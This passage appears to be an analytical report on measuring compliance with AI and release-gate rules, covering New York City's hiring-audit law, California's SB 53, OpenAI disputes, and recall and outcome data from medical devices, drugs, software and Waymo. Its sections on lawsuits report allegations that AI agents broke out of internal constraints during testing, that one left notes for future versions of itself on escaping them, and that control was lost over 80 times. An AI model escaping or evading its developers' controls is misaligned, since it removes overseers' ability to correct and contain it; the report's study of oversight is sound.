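Measuring how often companies break their own rules or the law requires a list of everyone each rule applies to and a count of who complied. For AI, that list is usually missing. The most useful counts are of compliance with a New York City law on hiring software, in force since July 2023. The rules for the most capable models are newer, and the main disputes about them have so far led only to accusations, a lawsuit and official questions.

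### Missing numbers in safety reports

Kaur, who calculated how many clean prompts a safety claim needs, also reviewed nine public documents about frontier models. Only one result in the nine documents included exact numbers of both failures and trials. No result included the information about related prompts that readers need to judge how much evidence the trials provide. The result with both numbers is presumably the four problem prompts out of 328 in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which was one of the nine documents.

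A failure percentage is hard to interpret without the number of failures and the number of tests. Suppose a developer reports that a model gave harmful answers to 0.4% of test prompts. If the model failed on 1 prompt out of 250, the true rate could be as high as 1.9%, with 95% confidence. If it failed on 40 out of 10,000, the upper limit is about 0.5%. A regulator with a pass mark of 1% could accept the second result but not the first.

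Kaur calls the review preliminary and is developing a fuller one. The sample of nine documents is small, and the missing figures may well exist in the developers' internal records. Kaur also didn't check the documents against a law or a promise, so the missing figures show poor disclosure, not a breach. Leaving them out may even hurt developers, because Kaur argues that a test with no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts would justify a stronger claim about harms that occur at a rate of 1 in 100 than any current system card makes.

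Outsiders can check a report's timing more easily than its contents. According to the National Law Review, California requires developers to publish the report at or before launch, so the launch and publication dates are enough to prove that a report was late, unless the developer can argue that the new version wasn't a substantial modification. The European Code of Practice can allow 15 working days for the full report, so a report that comes a week after launch could break the rules in California but not in Europe.

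### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 would probably apply if the bank from the earlier examples used software to rank applicants for jobs in the city. The law requires an independent auditor to check such a tool for race and sex bias every year. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people from each group, then divides each rate by the highest one. If the tool picks 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. According to AI Audits USA, a website about these audits, a ratio below 0.80 counts as a sign of possible discrimination. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

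For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the audits and notices, searching as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). SHRM, a human resources association, quoted journalism professor Hilke Schellmann calling the law "absolutely toothless".

The study itself draws a more cautious conclusion, because an employer with no posted audit isn't necessarily breaking the law. Some employers don't use such software, and others use it but have decided that the law doesn't apply to them. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist" a decision, so an employer can argue that its recruiters make the real choices. SHRM reports that lawmakers narrowed the scope late in the drafting, and the final law leaves employers to judge whether they are covered.

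Some employers stopped using the tools because of the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals*, about the same research, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find the audits and notices or make use of them. Some employers are presumably breaking the law, but an outsider can't tell which.

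So the study can't give a compliance rate. If a tenth of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, 18 audits would mean that about 46% of those employers complied. If half did, the rate would be about 9%.

Gerchick et al. (2025) had the same difficulty in a wider search. They collected every public audit they could find by early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although, according to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies used hiring software. This gap does not by itself show that companies broke the law, because not every large company hires in New York City and a lot of hiring software does nothing that the law covers.

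Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. They concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime, partly because it fails to clearly define key terms. The interviews help explain why audit counts are hard to interpret, though 16 interviews can't show how common a problem is.

### The state's audit of the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's report, published in December 2025, called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among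 the reasons for this finding.

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, so its figures alone would have suggested that nearly all of them complied. In the audit, the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. If all 17 were real breaches and included the one that the department found, the department had detected about 6% of them.

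This official finding is about the department, not the employers. The 17 instances are potential breaches, and each employer might have an explanation. We also can't infer much about the whole city from 32 companies. But the comparison doesn't need a representative sample, because both sets of reviewers looked at the same companies.

According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. These are the employers most likely to be in breach. Complaints from applicants can't solve this problem, because people who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. The department has since promised to enforce the law more proactively, according to AI Audits USA.

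New York City similarly relies on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (September 2026). A city spokesperson pointed out that the city's latest annual report listed a record number of tools. Agencies may be reporting more fully or just using more AI, and the total doesn't show how many tools they left out.

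### A disputed release under California's law

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, such as measures to prevent them from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI had classified the model as high-risk but didn't appear to have added those safeguards before launch, Fortune (2026) reported.

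OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, which it said required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model. The clarification may be what OpenAI had always meant, but outsiders can't confirm that from a report published after OpenAI had already made its decision.

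It is unclear whether the model had reached the threshold. Sam Altman, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), called it "our first model that hits ‘high’ for cybersecurity", but OpenAI's report on the model said the company was treating it as High without definitive evidence that it reached that level. The report also said the model could take on long-running tasks, which may or may not be what the framework means by autonomy. A definition of long-range autonomy and a test score, both dated before launch, would have settled much of the argument.

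After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that an internal model appeared to have met OpenAI's definition of Critical, its highest level of cyber capability. OpenAI's framework requires specific safeguards before the company continues developing such a model. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, read the framework the same way. Neither had OpenAI's test results, so these are informed readings of a public document rather than findings. In August, eWeek reported that OpenAI was overhauling its safety controls as its models reached the Critical threshold, but this doesn't establish what the company knew in July.

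### California's suit against OpenAI

On 4 August a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI that it "may have violated" state and federal law, including consumer protection law. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) lists warning signs before the break-in. In one case, an agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. The letter takes these details from press reports, so it isn't independent evidence for them.

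California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its heading, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were strictly controlled, while breaking its own internal policies and missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The state makes these claims "based on information and belief" and still has to prove them.

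OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so nobody disputes that it happened. The court will have to decide whether OpenAI misled people and whether its conduct was unlawful. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic's own incidents support the claim that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. But OpenAI could still have broken its own policies, even if the whole industry has the same problem.

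The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Like most of the results in Kaur's review, this number has no denominator. It would be alarming if OpenAI ran 1,000 tests, but if it ran 10 million, the number might reflect a company that looks hard for problems and counts them. Either way, the state is now using the figure as evidence against OpenAI in court, so other developers may conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents unless the law requires it.

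OpenAI has asked for a requirement of roughly this kind. In August it called for SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier, and an expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help the company by hindering competitors. Even if so, such a rule would give regulators better information.

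### The European Commission's questions

The European Commission is examining break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents during testing. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office was investigating both companies. In December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January, but a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment.

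A formal investigation wouldn't be a finding either, and this one would face a legal obstacle because the AI Act exempts research and the break-ins happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covers such research.

The Commission's questions and California's suit are mainly about how companies run their tests. They could lead to safer testing, but they will reveal little about whether companies follow their own gates when deciding on a release. Of these disputes, only the one over GPT-5.3-Codex is about a release decision.

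### Making compliance visible

Reviewers can measure compliance only if they know who has a duty, what triggers it and when the company met it. Someone also has to check. The rules differ a good deal on these points.

| Rule | Who must comply | Trigger | Dated record | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | No list; employers judge for themselves | Use of a tool that "substantially assists" a decision | Yearly audit, posted by the employer | City department |
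| California, SB 53 | No list, but size thresholds narrow the field | Launch of a new or substantially modified model | Public report by launch, with redactions | Attorney general |
| China, chatbot filing | Public list of filed services | Filing, then "important" updates | Assessment, sent to the regulator | Officials, before listing |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Launch | Report to the AI Office; public summary where needed | AI Office |

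New York could cheaply fix part of its problem with a public register in which every employer above a certain size declares whether it uses a covered tool, a tool it considers exempt, or no tool. A missing audit would then be a breach for the first group, and reviewers could check a sample of the declarations from the other two. The register would still depend on honest answers, as the city's list of its own tools does, but a false declaration is easier to punish than silence because the employer has put its position in writing.

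China's public list shows which chatbots have been through filing, so anyone who finds an unlisted one can ask why. It doesn't show whether a listed service repeated its assessment after an update. To check this, outsiders would need the date and result of each assessment, and a clearer definition of which updates count as "important".

A clear trigger also matters because companies usually interpret their own rules first. A phrase such as "any change to the model's weights, system prompt or tools" leaves much less room for argument than "substantially modified". But it would cover thousands of trivial changes, so a regulator might ask for a one-line record of most of them and a full report on a few. Reviewers could use the one-line records to check whether the company had classified its changes properly.

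Public records can also leave out the facts reviewers need most. California will publish yearly summaries of safety incidents, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The summaries will be anonymised and combined, so a reader could learn that the number of incidents had doubled, but not which company's gate had failed. Large developers must also report regularly to the state's emergency services office on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, as O'Melveny explains.

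Employees can see things that don't appear in any register. According to Skadden, SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing AI risk if they report violations of the law. It also requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give monthly updates to people who use it. An engineer could report that a release went ahead without a required test, even if the published report looked complete.

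Even with good records and protected staff, an enforcer has to look for violations. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible problems where the city had found one, and they didn't need a new law to do it. The cheapest way to measure an enforcer's detection rate is to repeat that check regularly, with a second team reviewing a random sample of the cases the first team cleared.

### Compliance and harm

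An employer can comply fully with Local Law 144 and still treat applicants badly. It could commission an audit, publish a ratio of 0.60 for Black applicants, post the notice and keep using the tool unchanged. The audit covers only race and sex, so it wouldn't reveal a tool that screens out older applicants or people with disabilities. It also wouldn't show whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Gerchick et al. cite auditors who have done this work and argue that the audit isn't a complete evaluation of a hiring tool.

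A frontier developer with a lenient framework could pass every part of a compliance review even if someone later uses its model to help carry out an attack. An employer that forgets to post the audit of a fair tool breaks the law but may have harmed nobody.

None of these reviews tracked what happened to the people affected. The students who checked 391 employers recorded what an applicant could find, but not who got the jobs. The law may have had its largest effect on employers that stopped using their hiring tools, but the counts would include them only as companies with no posted audit. Whether dropping the tools helped applicants depends on how fairly the recruiters who replaced the software chose among candidates.

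## Outcome data from products that already face release gates

Industries with older gates have better records of what happens after a release. The FDA publishes lists of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised and the devices that manufacturers later recalled. Researchers have also counted safety problems with medicines, failed software updates and crashes per mile. None of these counts comes from an experiment, so something other than the gate may explain each result.

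### Recalls of AI medical devices

Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that the manufacturer has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but doesn't have to run a new study in patients. The older product may also have had little testing.

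Some manufacturers do clinical studies anyway. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that half the devices had a reported clinical performance study when the FDA authorised them, while a quarter were explicitly reported as having none. Few of the studies were randomised trials. Devices pass much the same gate with very different amounts of evidence, so researchers can check whether the better-tested ones perform better afterwards.

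*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors, and 79 (43%) came in the first year after clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

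Part of that difference may arise because many AI devices, such as those the FDA cleared in 2023, are too new to have had a late recall. The study's survival estimates allow for this and still show the risk falling with time. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall within a year, followed by about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. Ordinary use seems to quickly expose faults that the gate missed.

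The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the device's specialty, when the FDA cleared it and whether its manufacturer was publicly traded. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch faster. Another possible explanation is that these companies sell more devices, and wider use gives people more chances to find a fault. The study didn't adjust for how widely hospitals used each device.

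A recall also means only that someone found a problem, not that the device harmed anyone, and a bad device that nobody monitors can have no recalls. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers, although they come from the FDA's own public data.

A follow-up suggests the link with clinical testing may be weaker than it first appeared. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices, including 43 that manufacturers had recalled.

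| Type of device | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The devices without a clinical study had three times the recall rate of those with one, but most of that gap disappeared after adjustment for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no earlier safety reports, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty around each figure was much larger than the difference. Hardware was a stronger predictor of recalls. Even after adjustment, devices that combined hardware with software had more than four times the recall risk of software alone. A clinical study of a scanner's software would do little to prevent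 a recall over a hardware fault such as a loose cable.

The two studies use largely the same FDA list, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Together they make it plausible that better clinical testing before release prevents some recalls, but the effect could be large or close to zero.

Ren and colleagues also found that the problems reported most often for recalled devices involved how people used them, such as not operating the software as the manufacturer expected. A gate that tests only the software's accuracy would miss these. The bank's gate has the same limitation if its test conversations come from engineers who know how the assistant works.

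AI systems that change often may be worse off than these devices. Device manufacturers usually don't change their software between submissions unless the FDA has agreed to a plan for changes. The risk of a recall also declines as a device ages. If it declines because users expose the faults over time, a chatbot updated every month is always in its riskiest period.

### Medicines approved close to a deadline

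The FDA promises to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. In a 2008 *New England Journal of Medicine* study of how these deadlines affected safety, Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. If reviewers cut their checks short to meet the deadline, drugs approved just before it should have more problems later.

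Fierce Healthcare's *Spotlight revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* reports that about 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. These figures cover 1993 to 2005 and correct data errors in the first version of the study. Carpenter admitted the errors but stood by the conclusion.

Those percentages amount to roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If four of the 13 were wrongly recorded as having had a severe problem, a simple comparison of the two groups would no longer be statistically significant.

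The dispute continued over a 2012 study by Carpenter and three co-authors. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, object that its analysis leaves out "obvious confounding variables" and that its data contain several clear errors. The difficulty of the decision is one confounder that any study of this kind has to deal with. Reviewers can approve a straightforward drug early, but they may argue about a doubtful one until the last week. Approvals of doubtful drugs would then cluster near the deadline, and those drugs would have more safety problems even if the FDA had unlimited time.

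If the effect is real, it applies fairly directly to AI, because a launch date is also a deadline, as were the 24 hours that Anthropic allowed for its first review of Mythos Preview. Each rushed decision about a model affects users for less time than one about a drug, because a developer may replace a model within months, while a drug can stay on the market unchanged for decades. However, developers make many more of these decisions.

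Carpenter's finding also doesn't show that slower reviews are better overall. A regulator could keep a fast schedule and let reviewers miss a deadline when they have unresolved doubts. Whether it should slow all reviews depends on what patients lose by waiting.

### The harm that delay does

The main argument against strict gates is that delay also hurts people. Safety databases may include deaths from a drug's side effects, but they don't include deaths that occur because a useful drug was still under review, and the families may never learn that the drug existed. Because officials get blamed for deaths from side effects and seldom for deaths from delay, they have a reason to demand more testing than patients would choose for themselves.

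Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year. Approving it after 19 months instead of 33 would save about 1,170 people. Suppose also that the faster review raised the chance of a severe safety problem by ten percentage points, the gap in Carpenter's corrected figures. The problem would have to kill more than 11,000 people for the slower review to save more lives on average.

Few drugs save 1,000 lives a year. If a drug works no better than existing treatments, patients lose almost nothing by waiting for it, so releasing it sooner isn't worth even a small extra risk. The case against strict gates is strongest when a new product is much better than what people use while they wait for it.

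It also applies to the bank's assistant. Suppose the current version mishandles 15 fraud reports a week and a new version would mishandle five. A six-week outside review would leave 60 customers without help that the new version would have given them. Suppose also that the review has a 10% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise affect 25 customers a week. If staff would have spotted the fault after two weeks, the review spares five customers on average, far fewer than the 60 who go without help. If nobody would have noticed it for a year, the review spares 130 on average, which makes it worth the delay.

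Delay harms more people than those waiting for one release. A slow gate can delay fixing a fault that is already hurting users. It can also discourage developers from making small improvements, because each one needs the same paperwork as a large one. Companies with plenty of money and lawyers can handle the delays and paperwork more easily than new competitors.

The weak point in the argument is that it assumes the new version is better, which is what a gate is supposed to check. OpenAI's GPT-4o update had also looked like an improvement. Early detection also doesn't limit the damage from harms that can't be undone, such as a model helping someone build a weapon. A sensible gate would be quick for changes that a developer can reverse and slow for releases that could do irreversible harm. A uniform standard can allow for this by putting the two in different classes, as long as nobody can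 move a release into the easier class to meet a launch date.

### Outside approval of software changes

Ordinary software provides the best evidence on frequent releases. Many companies require someone outside the development team to approve each change, either a senior manager or a committee called a change advisory board. DORA, a research programme now part of Google Cloud, has surveyed technology workers about practices like this for more than a decade.

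DORA's 2019 report, summarised in *Streamlining change approval*, found that outside approval was associated with slower delivery. It found no evidence of an association with a lower change fail rate, the share of releases that need immediate repair. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, had reported the same results from surveys from 2014 to 2017, in which companies with outside approval also took longer to recover from failures. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* adds that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. However, DORA's performance measures include speed, so slow approval alone could make an organisation a low performer.

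DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them together. A release with 30 changes has more ways to fail than a release with one, and engineers take longer to work out which change caused a failure. DORA reports that its data supported this hypothesis.

The surveys have a serious confounder, however. Some companies set up an approval board because their releases keep failing, as Octopus Deploy acknowledges. A company might have to repair 20% of its releases, create a board and get the figure down to 15%. If companies without boards also average 15%, a survey would find no difference, even though the board had prevented a quarter of the failures. The surveys also rely on what workers report about their own employers.

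Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had more direct data from its review of about a million changes at financial firms, according to sysdesign-wiki, a reference site on software design. The firms' review boards approved over 90% of the major changes they looked at, and some boards rejected none in 2019. As with Maiorano's gate, so few rejections could mean that the boards were lenient or that the changes were sound. Another sysdesign-wiki page reports that the regulator also found releases were more likely to succeed at firms that made them smaller and more frequent. This fits DORA's explanation, though firms with better engineers may also find it easier to release often.

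The process DORA recommends instead is also a gate. A colleague on the team reviews each change, automated tests run on it, and monitoring finds faults early so engineers can correct them quickly. The development software records the review and approval, which gives the company an audit trail without extra paperwork. DORA's evidence therefore counts against approval by people who are far from the work and may not understand it, but not against outside testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute, who attack a system for weeks and report how they broke it.

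DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers and found that 95% relied on AI. Those who used it more reported faster delivery but less stable releases. DORA found no sign that AI use reduced the harm from instability, although some people argue that it does by helping teams repair things quickly. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. These are correlations too, but they suggest that fast repair doesn't make up for weak checks. Faster delivery also makes a weekly approval meeting harder to defend, since it would have more changes to consider in the same hour.

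Software resembles AI systems more than drugs or devices do in how fast it changes, but its failures come to light differently. When an update breaks a payment page, engineers often know within minutes and can restore the old version, whereas OpenAI took days to recognise GPT-4o's flattery. Small releases and quick rollback should work well for faults that monitoring can detect, but they offer much less protection when the only sign of a fault is that some customers believed bad advice.

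### Waymo's release criteria

Driverless cars combine an AI system, repeated software releases and an outcome that other people record. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published the criteria it uses to approve each version. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve. Some concern process, such as whether engineers have finished the safety analyses and dealt with the reported bugs. Others concern performance:

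- avoiding crashes that other road users cause, compared with a model of a sober and attentive driver
- predicted collisions per million miles
- stops that block traffic
- obeying the rules of the road
- behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists
- situations likely to cause serious injury

Waymo sets the targets before each evaluation cycle. A specialist reports on each criterion, a committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can also approve a version with limits, such as a maximum mileage, fewer miles in certain cities or a gradual rollout. Staff then check whether the cars drive as well as the tests predicted.

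Even so, this isn't strictly a uniform standard. Waymo doesn't publish the targets, and the board weighs all twelve criteria together. The board seldom decides on one failing indicator alone, although single events have blocked whole deployments. Everyone who decides works for Waymo, including the reviewers whose job is to challenge the process.

Waymo also publishes a comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel, up to June 2026.

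| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used legally required crash reports and published the data so that others can repeat the analysis. It adjusted the human figures for where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. The human figures also include drunk drivers and people in older cars, so a sober driver in a new car would compare better. These factors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

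The comparison is much weaker evidence about the gate because it is between Waymo's cars and human drivers, not between tested and untested software. A very good driving system might have the same record after a cursory review. To attribute the record to the gate, researchers would need to know how the versions that Waymo rejected would have driven.

### The school buses

Waymo's gate missed at least one fault that the company could trace to a particular release. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration describes cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

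The cars already had a feature to stop them obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this problem in earlier releases. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus as being in the way, and make it move. As with the GPT-4o update, the fault appeared only in combination, in this case of the existing feature and the new predictions. Waymo's criteria cover both traffic rules and pedestrians, but its gate evidently did not cover this situation.

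The gradual rollout didn't reveal the fault either. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known incident came on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the corrected software reached the cars between 5 and 17 November, so the fault was on the road for eight weeks after the first known incident. It affected all 3,067 cars and led to 12 traffic citations, but no collisions.

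The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses, five of them after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. By mid-January the count was 24, and Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that the latest incident happened after the December recall.

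That January case had a different cause. According to the preliminary account in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly for the bus, then prompted a remote worker to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was loading children. A better software release could have corrected the worker's mistake only by letting the car override the answer. A gate for this product has to test the remote workers as well as the code.

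NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers a later Waymo recall of cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road.

Waymo's cars can pass school buses illegally and still have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A fault that appears only in one rare situation barely affects an average over 271 million miles, particularly if nobody gets hurt. AI developers have a harder problem because they have no such average. Waymo knows how many miles its cars have driven, and the police and the government keep their own crash records. Nobody keeps an equivalent count of people who came to harm after following a chatbot's advice.

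### What is tested, by whom and for how long

A tempting conclusion from these four industries is that the details of a gate matter more than its existence. The data support this unevenly.

The outcome data best support release gates for the problems those gates test for. AI devices with clinical studies had fewer recalls in both sets of figures, and the school-bus fault got through a demanding review that evidently didn't test the situation in which it occurred. But the adjusted device figures are too uncertain to show how much difference better testing would make, and the school-bus fault is a single case.

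The evidence that independent testers improve outcomes is poor, and some of it points the other way. The FDA lets accredited outside firms review some devices. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 5.5% of the devices eligible for outside review and 4.1% of the others, but the eligible devices looked safer after adjustment. Neither result means much, because eligibility doesn't show who reviewed a device. DORA found no benefit from approval by people outside the team, and Waymo has a strong crash record with an entirely internal gate. The clearest contribution from outsiders came after release, when a school district kept counting incidents after the company had announced a fix.

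In Carpenter's study, drugs approved near a deadline may have had more problems, but software changes that waited longer for approval apparently didn't have fewer. These findings are compatible if safety depends on how long a competent person spends examining the product, not on the total time before approval. A software change can wait two weeks in a queue and then get only a ten-minute review.

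These data can't show whether a gate is needed at all, because almost everything in them went through one. The FDA had authorised every device and drug, Waymo's board approved each release, and software teams without an approval board often have tests and a colleague's review. The recall database also leaves out devices that the FDA rejected and those that manufacturers never submitted because they expected the FDA to reject them. If most of the gate's benefit comes from keeping those devices off the market, a study of recalls would miss nearly all of it.

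## Studies that would show whether gates reduce harmful releases

To find out whether gates prevent harm, researchers need to compare AI releases that went through a gate with similar releases that didn't. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), for example, catalogues responses to AI incidents but doesn't measure whether those responses reduced harm.

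The closest real case is the firm that Zhang and Esposito studied, whose AI agent interviews job applicants. The firm scored changes on a test channel before releasing them. Between spring and early summer 2026, reviewers' average rating on that channel fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, but the decline never reached real applicants. The gate may have prevented that, but no entry in the change log cites an evaluation finding, so the engineers may have noticed the problem themselves.

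### Defining and counting harmful releases

Researchers have to define a harmful release before they see the results, or they could choose whichever definition favours their view. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which event counts as harm, and over what period. The bank could measure what share of customers who report fraud to the assistant in the four weeks after a release get no human help within an hour. It might call the release harmful if that share is above 2%, or 40 of the 2,000 customers who report fraud in that time.

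A study also has to include every release, not just the harmful ones, and record how much people used each one. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents doesn't separate how dangerous a system is from how widely people use it and how likely anyone is to report a problem.

News reports are a poor substitute for such records. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared driverless-car incidents in a database built from news reports with the collision reports that California requires, in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions, and the correlation between the two series was only 0.12. Harm from chatbots is even harder to count from news reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) notes that slow-building harms, such as emotional dependence,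 rarely produce an event that anyone reports.

Closer monitoring can also make an effective gate look useless. Suppose 10% of releases are harmful without a gate and 5% with one. Companies with gates probably monitor their products more closely too, so suppose they notice 80% of their harmful releases and other companies notice 40%. Both groups would then report that 4% of their releases were harmful.

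Epidemiologists call this surveillance bias. *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer* (Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero, 2023) defines it as a difference in frequency that comes from how people look for a condition and not from the actual risk. The effect can be large. In *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of studies of brain-injury patients, doctors found blood clots in 5.5% of patients when they scanned only those who seemed to need it, 15.1% with one routine scan, and 20.7% with two scans a week.

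The best remedy is to monitor gated and ungated releases in the same way. Outside reviewers could grade a random sample of conversations from every release without knowing which releases had gone through a gate. The same reviewers should grade both groups, because scores can vary widely between reviewers. Zhang and Esposito found that two reviewers who scored interviews from the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's improvement over five months (0.53). Reviewers should also record when they looked for harm and found none, so that readers can tell a safe release from one that nobody checked.

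### How many releases a study needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in harmful releases from 10% to 5%. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of releases they need in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen risk and power. With 0.10 and 0.05, this gives about 430.

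| Harmful releases without a gate | With a gate | Releases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | about 200 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |

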